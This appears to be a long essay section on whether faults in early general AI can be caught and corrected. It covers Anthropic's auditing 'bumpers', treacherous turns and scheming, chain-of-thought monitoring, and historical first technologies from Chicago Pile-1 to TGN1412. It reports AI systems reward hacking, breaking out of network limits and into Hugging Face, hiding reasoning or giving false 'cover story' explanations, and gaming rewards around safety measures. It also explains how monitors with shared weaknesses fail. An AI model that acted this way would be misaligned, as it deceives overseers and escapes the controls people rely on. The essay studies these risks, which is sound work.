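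MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* disputes the argument's premise that progress will be gradual. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the later name of the Singularity Institute, whose "Scary Idea" Goertzel had criticised, though the piece speaks only for its writer. The writer points out that forecasters call progress continuous when new results follow the trend of past results. Such progress is predictable, but it can still be extremely fast. OpenAI expects the world after AGI to differ from today's more than today's differs from that of the 1500s, and expects the transformation to begin within a few years. In the writer's view, nobody can predict centuries of change in a few years and also call the process gradual.

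Suppose, for illustration, that AI ability on some measure doubles every four months and that researchers need a year to understand and fix a certain fault. Although the growth is perfectly regular, by the time the fix is ready the newest models are eight times as capable, by that measure, as the model it was designed for.

This is a good objection, but it doesn't fully answer OpenAI's argument, which depends on the size of the step from one system to the next. Even when progress is fast, a developer can keep the steps small by building and releasing new versions often, but it then has very little time to learn from each one. OpenAI does not say whether it would choose larger steps or less time to learn from each version.

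The MIRI writer also objects to OpenAI's preference for experience over theory, arguing that scientists have no duty to run an experiment that may well kill everybody just because theory leaves some uncertainty. Few people would disagree with that. The dispute is over whether an early general system is such an experiment, and OpenAI would presumably answer that it is not.

### How Anthropic's bumpers would work

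A plan for correcting early systems needs to say who looks for faults, when, and what happens next. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, does this in Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*. A child who is new to bowling will nearly always roll the ball into the gutter, but with bumpers along the gutters it will usually hit some pins. Bowman proposes the equivalent for an early AGI with the ability of a human expert in at least some important fields. His developers don't need to understand alignment well enough to get it right. They need to notice when they have got it wrong. The process has seven steps:

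1. Developers start with a pretrained model, one that has learned from a huge body of data but that nobody has yet turned into an assistant.
2. They fine-tune it (train it further) to be helpful, harmless and honest. They use people's preferences between answers, preferences that other models supply by following written principles, and rewards for completing tasks.
3. At several points during this training they audit the model by many methods at once. Some auditors try to provoke bad behavior, some question the model outside its usual role as an assistant, and some examine its internal workings.
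4. If an audit turns up a warning sign, such as a model that tampers with its rewards or fakes good behavior, they look for the cause. They can read the training logs, inspect the data, test saved copies of the model from earlier in the training, and run small experiments to check their explanation.
5. They rewind the training as far as necessary, change whatever seems to have caused the fault, and train the model again.
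6. They audit the new version and repeat the cycle until the warning signs stop. If the model keeps failing in the same way, they change plans and try to explain why the problem resists them.
7. They begin to use the model, both inside the company and outside it, and keep monitoring it. A serious warning sign sends them back to the fourth step.

Bowman also wants developers to tell other companies and governments what each warning sign taught them.

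Anthropic has already gone through a small version of the cycle. Tests of partly trained versions of Claude 3.7, a model from early 2025, found reward hacking on programming tasks, meaning that the model earned its reward without properly doing the work. Anthropic adjusted the fine-tuning, which partly fixed the problem. This is a fair example of developers catching a fault before release, but the incomplete fix is worrying for anyone who plans to use the same method on a much stronger system.

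Bowman's hypothesis is that the cycle will probably end after a fairly small number of attempts, and that a model which then shows no warning signs is very likely to be aligned. He says he isn't certain. He is optimistic because a dangerous model would have to do several things at once. It would have to plan harm without leaving a trace of the plan in its written reasoning or in the internal features that people can interpret. It would also have to tell a real opportunity from the many fake ones that testers had built, and do all this without being much cleverer than the people who spot-check its work. He doesn't trust any single check, but he expects half a dozen good ones to be enough.

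A series of checks is much more reliable if the checks fail independently than if they share a weakness. Suppose, hypothetically, that each of six checks catches a dangerous model 70% of the time. If they fail independently, a dangerous model gets past all six with a probability of 0.3⁶, or about 0.07%. But if 5% of dangerous models have a trait that defeats every check, the probability rises to about 5.1%, and adding more checks with the same weakness will hardly reduce it.

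A developer mostly wants to know how likely a model that passes the checks is to be dangerous. This depends on the share of training attempts that produce an aligned model, *a*, as well as the chance that the checks miss a dangerous one, *m*. If aligned models always pass and the developer retrains until a model passes, the chance that this model is dangerous is (1 − *a*)*m* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)*m*).

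| | Half of attempts produce an aligned model | One attempt in a hundred does |
|---|---|---|
| Independent checks (miss 0.07% of dangerous models) | 0.07% | 6.7% |
| Checks with a shared weakness (miss 5.1%) | 4.8% | 83% |

So the same six checks can justify great confidence or almost none. Bowman likewise says that any estimate depends on how likely one thought misalignment was beforehand. The developer doesn't know the true value of *a*, though a long run of failed attempts suggests that aligned models are rare.

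The table also assumes that each attempt is independent of the earlier ones. In practice the developer keeps adjusting the training until the alarms stop, and Anthropic's essay concedes that this gradually selects for models that can avoid triggering them. Bowman thinks a developer with excellent versions of all the checks might repeat this cycle thousands of times without much harm. With only two or three checks and some bad luck, a handful of attempts could produce a dangerous model that passes them.

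He therefore wants researchers to attack the bumpers. A team that knows every check would try to build a misaligned model that gets past them all and then takes a harmless imitation of a catastrophic action. If the team succeeds, the checks need work, but if it fails, the developer has only indirect evidence of safety, because the team can try only a few of the ways a model might go wrong. Other researchers work on restraining models that may be misaligned, so that any with bad aims would have little chance to act on them.

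Bowman says the plan has an upper limit. A system much better than people at reasoning might be harder to align by existing methods, so the cycle might never end. A system much better than people at AI safety research might get around the checks in ways no human attacker had thought of, and then passing them would be little evidence that it was safe. The plan therefore suits a first general system of roughly human ability, which is what most people who hold the demonstration view expect. It offers much less protection against the kind of machine that Good and Yudkowsky had in mind.

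### Good behavior from a weak system

Bostrom calls the opposite possibility a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak, and cooperates more as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough, it strikes without warning or provocation and begins to remake the world according to its real goals.

The middle part of that definition causes the most trouble for anyone who wants to learn from early systems. A developer whose models behave better with each generation will naturally think that its methods are working. But the behavior of Bostrom's treacherous system would improve in the same way, because a smarter system better understands what its developers want to see. If both explanations predict the same improvement, observing it gives us no reason to prefer either one.

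In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith explains why a system might behave like this without any malice. People tend to shut down or modify an AI they find to be misaligned, and either would usually stop it from achieving its goals, whatever they are. A misaligned AI therefore has a reason to look aligned until it has enough power to stop pretending. Carlsmith calls this version "strategic betrayal". He notes that engineers who investigate air crashes have an easier job, because planes don't deceive anyone about when they will crash.

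Goertzel and Bostrom could agree on all of this and still disagree about timing. The sordid stumble requires a system to have bad aims and hide them badly for long enough that somebody notices. Goertzel pictured a system that learns about people as it grows up, like a child, and children are poor liars for years. Language models, by contrast, learn from a great deal of text about lying, spying and office politics before their developers train them to pursue goals, so by the time a model has bad aims, it may already know how to hide them.

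On the other hand, the models of 2026 have made many mistakes. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July left written records of what they were doing. So knowledge of deception does not by itself make a system good at deceiving, and the clumsy period that Goertzel expected seems to have happened, at least in part.

A system could also become dangerous without ever having deceived anyone. One of Bostrom's examples is an AI whose final goal is to make people smile. While it is weak, it is pleasant and useful because that is the best way to get smiles. Once it can paralyse people's faces into permanent smiles, that becomes its best method. A search of its thoughts the day before would have found no hostile intentions. Bowman's checks might still help, but they would have to detect that the system's goal was slightly wrong, which is harder than catching it in a lie.

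Yudkowsky has a similar worry about training. Developers can train a system only in conditions where its mistakes are survivable, but they need it to behave well in conditions where a mistake would not be. He thinks these conditions differ greatly, because a system that could take over has options that no weaker system had. The first time a system has those options would be the first critical try, and nobody could correct the training after a failure.

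Training does often carry over to new situations, and today's models would be useless if it didn't. Bowman argues that current systems differ from human-level automated researchers in degree. Testers can also narrow the gap between tests and real use by staging realistic opportunities for harm in safe conditions. This works only as long as the model can't detect the staging, and The Information reported that Anthropic's Mythos mentioned more often than earlier models that it was being tested.

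Goertzel said in 2015 that the treacherous turn was possible but that there was no particular reason to expect it, and he proposed experiments on AIs below human level to find out when it occurs. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes later experiments of roughly this kind. Researchers trained simple agents by trial and error in a simple environment, with a signal or another agent representing an observer, and set the rewards so that a treacherous turn would be advantageous. No such turn arose by itself, but the researchers then found it easy to train the behavior in deliberately.

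The first result slightly supports Goertzel's view, since even a reward for treachery did not produce it. But the agents were very simple, and Bostrom's argument is about systems that understand their own situation. An agent can't pretend for an observer if it is too limited to work out that somebody is watching and why that matters. The second result shows at least that this kind of behavior is possible in trained agents.

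At the time of writing, Bowman knew of essentially no case in which a real model had become misaligned by itself in a way that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. The faults that researchers did find usually came from understandable errors in training. This is some evidence that people can correct early systems, but the known cases would not include a model that had deceived every tester and had not yet acted. The record is better evidence that developers can trace and explain the faults they find than that they find all of them.

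### AI researchers that repair AI

Both companies hope that AI will do much of the work of fixing faults in AI systems. Bowman expects early general systems to automate a good part of safety research at the level of human experts before anyone has to align a strongly superhuman system. OpenAI also believes it can use greater intelligence to align superintelligence, but says nobody has yet proved this. If they are right, correction might keep up with progress, because the systems that need correcting would also help people fix them faster.

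In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its automated researchers had mitigated all ten of the failures they were given. This encouraging result is the most direct support so far for the claim that faults can be corrected, since it shows AI systems reducing faults in AI without people having to devise each remedy. But mitigating a failure only makes it rarer or less harmful, which may be enough for rude answers but far from enough for sabotage. Somebody had also already identified these failures, and the treacherous turn is a worry about faults that nobody has identified, so the result does little to ease that worry.

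The MIRI writer objects to the whole plan because nobody knows how to make an AI that reliably tries to solve the alignment problem, and doing so would itself require a solution to that problem. A developer that pushes its systems towards the level at which they could solve it is also pushing them towards the level at which they could cause a global catastrophe. The writer says that we don't know where these two levels are, how far apart they lie, or whether they differ at all. If systems reach the dangerous level first, following the plan would get people killed before it produced a solution.

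The evidence from 2026 only partly answers this question. AI systems have started to do useful safety work and have not caused a catastrophe, so they do seem to become useful for *some* alignment research before they become capable of catastrophe. But OpenAI once said that aligning a system much smarter than people would need new scientific and technical breakthroughs, and a system capable of those would presumably be good at many other things, some of them dangerous. How far the easier alignment work can take people before they need the harder kind is an important open question.

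A separate difficulty is that a misaligned automated researcher could do its job badly on purpose, for example by overlooking a fault in its successor or by reporting that a successful experiment had failed. Bowman writes that developers who can't trust their automated researchers will at best lose most of the benefit of having them, and at worst will trust them anyway and fail to notice the sabotage. He therefore regards these systems as the first that really need to be aligned. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern". According to Axios, the company itself raised serious safety questions about systems that help to build more powerful successors, but had not answered them.

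### Losing sight of the reasoning

Many of the checks work better if people can follow what a model is thinking. For the past few years, models that reason at length have written out their steps before answering, so developers can read this chain of thought for signs of trouble, often with the help of another model.

Investigators of the Hugging Face break-in read the agents' written reasoning and could see that the agents had knowingly gone after an outside company's systems, according to Axios' *AI creators race to understand their creations* (2026). With a record like that, a developer has a real chance of finding out which part of the training went wrong. But the investigators read the reasoning only after the break-in, although it had been legible all along. Part of the problem is that agents now produce so much activity that people can't realistically watch it without using more AI.

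Researchers had warned that the advantage might not last. Al-Sibai's *Top AI Researchers Concerned They're Losing the Ability to Understand* reported on a July 2025 paper by 40 researchers, many at the leading companies. They said that a chain of thought can reveal an intention to misbehave, but that nothing guarantees it will stay readable. Depending on how developers train them, more advanced models might no longer need to reason in words, or might disguise their reasoning after learning that someone is reading it. Bowen Baker of OpenAI, who co-wrote the paper, thought the advantage could be gone in a few years unless people worked to preserve it.

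Reading a model's written reasoning is one way to catch its faults, and this has begun to get harder. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said that the model writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). The company said it had not intended this and denied that Astra was thinking in a hidden layer instead. It also disputed a press report that a new technique for improving performance had made the model's thoughts less transparent. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects monitoring to keep getting harder. Sydney Von Arx, a safety researcher who founded the nonprofit Nightingale, called the loss of insight "an even bigger deal than Hugging Face".

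Astra complicates both views. In OpenAI's test of impossible tasks, its predecessor often went beyond its permitted target, but Astra never did. This seems to fit the demonstration view, in which a developer sees a model misbehave and the next model no longer does. But Astra may have learned to respect limits in general, or only in situations that resemble the test. A readable chain of thought would be one of the better ways to tell, and the same release left less of it to read.

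It is not very reassuring either that OpenAI did not intend the change. If the company had deliberately given up readable reasoning for speed, it could choose differently next time. A side effect of making models better is likely to recur, including in other companies' models, unless developers are willing to give up something to prevent it.

In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported more serious claims from more than two dozen people who knew of the debates inside the two companies. They said the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning entirely and sometimes give a "cover story", a chain of thought that satisfies the people monitoring it but does not show how the model reached its conclusion. They also said that as models improve, they get better at gaming their training rewards, which can include getting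 around safety measures when that earns a higher score.

Nobody has published the tests behind these claims, and the sources are anonymous. The sources may also disagree about what counts as a cover story, since a model can give an inaccurate account of its reasoning without meaning to mislead anyone, as people often do. But there are many sources, and the companies do not deny the claims in the statements Mills quotes.

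If the reports are accurate, they weaken the argument for correction more than the change in Astra does. When a model writes less, its developer has less information but knows that some is missing. A false explanation is worse because the developer may believe it, and a monitoring system that reads it will report no problem. Bowman notes that readable reasoning makes many of his bumpers more effective, so a false explanation would also weaken several of them at once, which is the shared weakness in the lower row of the table.

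Still, researchers noticed the models' false explanations, so they must have had other evidence of what the models were doing. As long as they can catch false explanations by checking them against such evidence, the period when models are clumsy enough to be caught isn't over. It is impossible to say how many they have missed.

The companies have had less success fixing faults. Mills's sources said that researchers have no technical solution for controlling the most advanced models. Some insiders think they can find one, and others want the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI has held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In these cases the fault appeared in time, as Goertzel said it would, and the developers recognised it but had no fix they trusted.

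Developers have found it easier to correct their own procedures than their models. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an internal research model broke through the limits on its network access, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026). The company now requires developers to disconnect frontier models' training environments from the internet and to assess the risks at several stages of development. These rules make another escape less likely, but they don't change what the model will try to do.

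## What do the first versions of earlier technologies show?

Like AI developers, earlier physicists, biologists, programmers and drug companies tried powerful new technologies without fully knowing what they would do. Some first versions behaved almost exactly as their builders had calculated, while others injured people within hours.

### How often technology jumps

If technology usually improves in small steps, the first machine of a new kind will be only a little more powerful than the one before it, which would support the demonstration view. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) looked for exceptions. The researchers collected technologies that somebody suspected of having jumped ahead, chose a measure for each, such as the height of the tallest structure, and calculated how fast it had been improving. They then measured each jump by how many years of progress at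 the earlier rate had arrived at once. For example, suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by two a year, and reaches 800 with a new invention. That is 100 years of progress in five years, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts called a jump large if it was a century or more, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new result to lie well outside it.

Of 38 trends in about 21 areas, 20 at some point jumped ahead by at least ten years' worth of progress, and 15 by at least a hundred. Many of those jumps may come from patchy data, and only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust. These include an Egyptian pyramid, a giant steamship, two telegraph cables, a superconductor and the atomic bomb.

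Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) contain at least one large, robust jump. AI Impacts treats such figures as loose upper bounds, because it looked where it expected to find jumps. The 32% also counts a jump at any point in the period examined, which ranged from a few decades or less for some trends to thousands of years for others. A better guide to whether the next machine will be a great leap is the share of new data points that were large, robust jumps, which averaged 1.4%. For AI, the study found no jump of more than ten years in ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018, or in image-recognition scores in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won the main competition. But the study had only two earlier years of image-recognition results for comparison, and it was last updated in April 2020, before the boom in chatbots.

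Gradual progress can also produce a sudden jump, as Katja Grace explains in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020). The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the ocean until one could fly the roughly 1,600 miles required. People could have predicted the jump from aeroplane range, but not from the crossing record alone. The same could happen in AI if a system's ability to finish long projects depended on a skill that had been improving slowly for years.

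### A jump in performance is not a jump in danger

Most of the ten events did little or no harm. The Pyramid of Djoser was 62.5 metres tall, while the record height had risen only from five metres to thirteen over the previous seven thousand years or so. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. A boiler explosion on its maiden voyage killed six people, but this was no worse than accidents on ordinary ships. The Paris Gun of the First World War could fire a shell 25 miles into the air, when the previous record that Grace knows of was about one mile. It was a poor weapon because its shells were small and it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city.

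Nuclear weapons were the obvious exception. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives had improved from roughly half the power of the same weight of TNT to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT, a jump that AI Impacts equates to around seven thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. But AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar, so someone looking only at cost might have missed the importance of the first bomb, which let a single aircraft destroy a city.

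A first version can also be dangerous without setting a performance record. A small computer worm crippled thousands of machines in 1988, and a small dose of an antibody drug nearly killed six men in 2006. Whether a new technology does harm depends on what it acts on and whether anyone can stop it. Performance charts usually leave out both, so individual cases are more informative.

### Chicago Pile-1

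Enrico Fermi's team built the world's first nuclear reactor, a pile of graphite bricks with lumps of uranium inside, under the stands of a sports ground in Chicago. A uranium atom that splits releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and keeps growing if *k* is above 1. Cadmium absorbs neutrons, so the team could lower *k* by pushing cadmium strips into the pile and raise it by pulling them out.

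With every strip removed, *k* was about 1.0006, and the reaction doubled roughly every minute, as Fermi reported in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (1952). This is surprisingly slow, because a generation of neutrons can pass in a thousandth of a second or less. The explanation is that a few neutrons come out late. In uranium-235 about 0.65% of them emerge from the fragments of the split atom after a delay, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Prompt and Delayed Neutrons*, which sorts them into six groups with half-lives from a quarter of a second to nearly a minute. Their effect on the pile is easy to estimate:

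- The delayed neutrons wait about 13 seconds on average. Averaged over all neutrons, the delay is 0.0065 × 13, or about 0.084 seconds per generation.
- At a *k* of 1.0006, the number of neutrons doubles in about 1,155 generations.
- The doubling time is therefore about 1,155 × 0.084, or 97 seconds.

Treating the six groups separately brings the answer down to about 75 seconds, which is close to what Fermi measured. (People often say that the pile doubled every two minutes. Fermi did give a "relaxation time" of two minutes, but that normally means the time to grow 2.7-fold. The official history, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, glosses it as the doubling time, which may be where the confusion began.)

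Without delayed neutrons, a generation would last only as long as a prompt neutron takes to split another atom. The Department of Energy gives about 0.0001 seconds for reactors that use water to slow the neutrons. Graphite takes longer. If it took 0.001 seconds in Fermi's pile, the pile's power would have doubled every 1.2 seconds, too fast for anyone to control by hand. From the half watt at which Fermi stopped the first run, it would have passed 200 watts in ten seconds and 30 megawatts in thirty, unless the heat had wrecked the pile first.

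A report of May 1942, which Smyth quotes, had already given measurements of the delays and put the delayed share of neutrons at about 1%. Fermi's team therefore knew before the experiment that they would have time to react as long as *k* stayed only slightly above 1.

Fermi's team also had good small-scale tests. They built thirty smaller piles that could not sustain a reaction (U.S. Department of Energy, *The First Reactor*, 1982), and they measured the final pile as it grew. Fermi plotted a quantity that would fall to zero at the layer where the reaction became self-sustaining. It was 149 at layer 36, 25 at layer 51 and 9.5 at layer 54. A straight line through the last two points reaches zero just before layer 56, where Fermi put the critical point. The team stopped at layer 57.

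The original design, however, had been wrong in the dangerous direction. The pile became critical at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates called for. Fermi concluded that earlier experiments had put *k* too low by about 0.003 or 0.004, which is at least five times the 0.0006 by which the finished pile exceeded 1. We can estimate what would have happened if the team had completed the sphere:

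- The actual pile, with an effective radius of 355 centimetres, needed a *k* of about 1.054 in its material to make up for neutrons escaping through the surface.
- That loss shrinks with the square of the radius. A full sphere as wide as the pile, with a radius of 388 centimetres, would have needed only about 1.045.
- The difference would have left *k* for the whole sphere at about 1.008.

Above a reproduction factor of roughly 1.0065, the reaction no longer has to wait for the delayed neutrons, so a complete sphere without cadmium might have run away quickly. The physicists would never have built it that way, since they put in cadmium strips well before the critical layer and checked the pile every day. But their forecast contained an error, and they avoided its consequences by measuring, which they could do because the danger grew gradually as they added each layer.

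On 2 December 1942 George Weil drew out the last control rod in steps, usually of six inches or a foot, and Fermi predicted where the neutron count would level off. Any one of the cadmium strips could stop the reaction. The team also had an automatic safety rod, an emergency rod held by a rope that a man stood ready to cut with an axe, and three men ready to flood the pile with cadmium solution. Late in the morning the automatic rod slammed into the pile because its safety point was too low. In the afternoon the pile ran for less than half an hour.

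The first nuclear reactor is a strong example of a first system as a demonstration, with two reservations. The experiment took place in a large city, and nobody notified the mayor or other elected officials, according to the University of Chicago's *First nuclear reactor explained*. Half a watt was also too little power to reveal everything that a big reactor would do. When engineers started the first full-scale plutonium reactor at Hanford, Washington, in 1944, it shut itself down within hours because the reaction was producing xenon, which absorbs neutrons. This surprise was harmless, though it could as easily have been dangerous, and the engineers overcame it because they had left room for extra uranium.

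### Trinity

Before the first atomic bomb test, in New Mexico in July 1945, physicists had to consider a possible outcome far worse than a wrecked reactor. Edward Teller had suggested in 1942 that the heat of the bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion would release more heat, the surrounding air would ignite in turn, and the fire would spread through the whole atmosphere. Teller later set out the argument against this in a report with Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, which Wiescher and Langanke explain in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024). It has three steps:

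1. Two nitrogen nuclei that fuse can release up to 17.7 million electron volts, most likely as they break up into magnesium and helium. That energy has to stay nearby to keep the fire going.
2. Some of it passes to electrons, which give it off as X-rays. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes.
3. The fire can spread only if fusion produces energy faster than radiation carries it away. The three physicists called the ratio of loss to production the "safety factor". As long as it is above 1, the fire goes out.

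Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists assumed a rate they thought was too high, based on the size of the nuclei, as if nearly every close collision led to fusion. Even at that rate, the energy lost was always greater than the energy fusion produced. According to the text of the report in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*, the lowest safety factor was about 1.6.

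The margin of 1.6 applies at temperatures of around a hundred billion degrees, with fusion rates that the physicists had deliberately exaggerated. A real bomb heats the air to a few million degrees, which is nowhere near hot enough. The argument therefore did not depend only on a margin that sounds thin when the risk is the end of the world.

Physicists had weaker grounds for ruling out ignition at the time of the test, because Teller's report dates from 1946, a year after Trinity. They relied instead on estimates by Hans Bethe, the head of theory at Los Alamos, and Wiescher and Langanke write that without data on fusion rates they could not call ignition impossible. Bethe was much more confident. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, he later said that he had never believed in the danger and that he had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation.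 Even the 1946 report ended by calling for more work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the fusion rates, which turned out to be lower than Teller had assumed.

Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, reportedly set a limit on the acceptable risk. The novelist Pearl Buck wrote in 1959 that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. (Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the odds as one in three million, which is nine times stricter.) Bethe denied that there was any such chance to calculate. If Compton did apply the three-in-a-million limit, it was looser than it sounds,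 because with about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945 it allowed roughly 7,000 expected deaths, not counting people who would have been born later.

The Trinity nuclear test did not ignite the atmosphere, but it dropped fallout on parts of New Mexico whose residents had received no warning. The physicists had dealt well with the risk of ignition, which would have killed everyone, but less well with the risk of fallout.

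### Recombinant DNA

Biologists in the early 1970s had a similar worry but could not settle it by calculation. They had learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria, usually *E. coli*, a species that lives in the human gut. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to use DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Colleagues asked him what would happen if the altered bacteria got into people, and he postponed the experiment.

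In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment until they understood the dangers better. One kind gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other joined the DNA of animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced most of the moratorium with graded containment, with precautions that depended on the estimated risk of the experiment.

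The US National Institutes of Health turned this into formal rules in 1976. Physical containment had four levels, from ordinary good practice at an open bench to sealed laboratories like those used for the deadliest germs. Biological containment relied on weakened strains of bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory, so an escape would probably do no harm. Researchers then tested the fear directly. In one set of experiments, they put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria, exposed mice to them, and found the DNA far less infectious in that form than as an ordinary virus. From 1978, the institutes relaxed the rules in stages.

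No epidemic followed, but we can't tell from that alone whether the danger was imaginary or the precautions worked. The same difficulty arises with GPT-6 Astra. After the moratorium, though, thousands of laboratories did the same experiments with much lighter precautions, and there was still no epidemic, so the original fear was probably exaggerated for most of this work. That doesn't mean the moratorium was a mistake, since it delayed research by some months when nobody could rule out the danger.

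### Three firsts that did harm

People who argue about whether Trinity was a reasonable risk tend to bring up Castle Bravo, as someone does in the online discussion *How much risk with first nuclear explosion test?*. Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954, yielded 15 megatons, between two and three times the forecast.

The bomb's fuel contained two isotopes (varieties) of lithium. The designers counted on lithium-6 to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, when neutrons struck it. They treated lithium-7, which made up more than half of the lithium, as practically inert. But the explosion's fast neutrons broke lithium-7 apart too, and each break produced tritium and another neutron, so the bomb had much more fuel than the designers had allowed for. Fallout reached inhabited islands, where people suffered radiation sickness before the Americans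 evacuated them. It also reached a Japanese fishing boat outside the declared danger zone, and one of the boat's 23 crew died that September.

A worst-case calculation covers only the reactions that somebody thought to include. Nuclear physicists lacked good data on an important reaction before both the Trinity and Castle Bravo tests. They used a deliberately high estimate for Trinity, but in effect assumed a value of zero for Bravo. The earlier hydrogen bomb test, in 1952, could not have revealed the mistake because it used liquid deuterium and no lithium.

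The Morris worm was a different kind of accident. On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself across the early internet through known flaws and weak passwords. Morris did not intend it to destroy anything. To avoid overloading a machine, the worm checked whether a copy was already running there. Morris realised that administrators could defeat it by making their machines always report a copy, so he had it install itself anyway one time in seven.

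Morris badly underestimated how often copies of the worm would reach the same machine. If copies tried a machine 70 times, it would end up with about ten extra copies, each using processor time and trying to spread further. By the usual estimate, about 6,000 computers, or a tenth of the internet, slowed to a crawl. A friend sent out instructions on Morris's behalf for stopping the worm, but the network was so clogged that they arrived too late to help much. Programmers at several universities took the worm apart and wrote fixes within a day or two. The worm was the most self-sufficient of the six first versions, and its one serious fault was a badly chosen reinfection rate.

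In the third case, six healthy men in London received a new antibody, TGN1412, on 13 March 2006. The drug was supposed to treat leukaemia and autoimmune disease by stimulating certain immune cells. Monkeys had tolerated a dose 500 times as high. Within about ninety minutes the men's immune systems began to attack their own bodies, and all six went into intensive care with failing organs. They survived, though one lost all his toes and parts of his fingers. The staff had started the infusions only about ten minutes apart, so the last man received the drug before the first had reacted to it.

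Researchers later found that the monkeys' relevant immune cells had stopped carrying the receptor the antibody was designed to stimulate, while the same cells in people still carry it. Pharmacologists can estimate the share of receptors a drug occupies as C / (C + K), where C is the drug's concentration in the blood and K is the concentration at which it occupies half of them.

- The dose was 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, or 7 milligrams for a man of 70 kilograms. In about 2.5 litres of blood plasma this comes to roughly 19 nanomoles per litre.
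- For this antibody K was about 1.9, so the drug would have occupied around 91% of the receptors.
- A dose a hundred times lower would have occupied about 9%.

In 2007, European regulators published guidance on trials of high-risk drugs. They advised companies to consider the lowest dose expected to have any biological effect in people, instead of relying only on the highest dose that animals can tolerate, and to leave an adequate interval between dosing the first volunteers. Waiting delays a trial by a few days at most, and in London it would probably have spared five of the six men.

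The factor of 500 was useless because the monkeys' safe dose had almost nothing to do with the human one. The margin at Trinity was only 1.6, but it was safe because the physicists had the mechanism right and had exaggerated the danger.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | Did theory put a limit on the worst outcome? | Could it spread? | Could people stop it? | Did smaller tests resemble the real event? |
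|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Pile-1 | Yes, on how fast the reaction would grow if *k* stayed low | No | Yes, with one cadmium strip | Yes, closely |
| Trinity | Yes, though with unmeasured fusion rates | Only if the air could burn | No | Partly |
| Recombinant DNA | No | Possibly, since bacteria multiply | Easily in the laboratory, perhaps not outside it | Yes, for most experiments |
| Castle Bravo | No, because it left out a reaction | The fallout did | No | No, because the earlier bomb had different fuel |
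| Morris worm | No | Yes | Yes, but slowly | No known realistic trial |
| TGN1412 | No, because the safe dose came from animals | No | No, though doctors could treat the effects | No |

The last column comes closest to separating the good outcomes from the bad. Where the builders could start with something small that behaved like the real thing, they found their errors with little harm. Fermi's team overestimated the size of its pile and the biologists overestimated their bacteria, and neither mistake hurt anyone. A theoretical limit helped but wasn't essential, since the biologists managed without one. The ability to stop the technology doesn't separate the groups, since people stopped the worm but nobody could have stopped Trinity once it went off.

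Whether the first version of a technology can spread affects how bad the worst outcome could be more than how likely it is. The drug TGN1412 could harm only the men who received it, however badly its makers had misjudged its safety. The Morris worm spread to thousands of computers whose owners had no connection to Morris.

A first general AI looks worse than the Chicago pile on most of these points. Developers can forecast fairly well how accurately a bigger model will predict text, but they have no equivalent of *k* for predicting which dangerous abilities it will have. Software can spread, and AI agents got past the limits of a test environment to break into Hugging Face. People can switch off a model while they control the machines it runs on, as they could contain bacteria while the bacteria were still in the laboratory. The rest depends on the last column, and Goertzel and Bostrom disagree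 about whether weak AI systems resemble strong ones.

### Turbojets and reactors

Yann LeCun likes to compare AI with aircraft. He argues that nobody in 1925 could have worked out how to make long-haul passenger jets safe, because the turbojet didn't exist yet. People now fly halfway around the world very safely on two engines, thanks to decades of careful engineering and gradual improvement rather than any secret method. He expects AI to become safe in the same way, and considers it premature to worry about controlling systems that nobody knows how to build.

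LeCun is right that engineers can't fix the details of a machine before they have a design, but jets became safe partly because engineers learned from crashes. In 1954, two Comets, the first model of jet airliner in service, broke up in the air, killing everyone on board. Investigators recovered wreckage from the sea and repeatedly pressurized another Comet's cabin with water until the metal cracked from fatigue. Their findings made later airliners safer. LeCun's comparison therefore assumes that people would survive a failure of the first general AI and learn from it, which the immediate-danger view denies. The comparison does show that a technology can be deadly in its first version and still be worth having, if the deaths are few enough.

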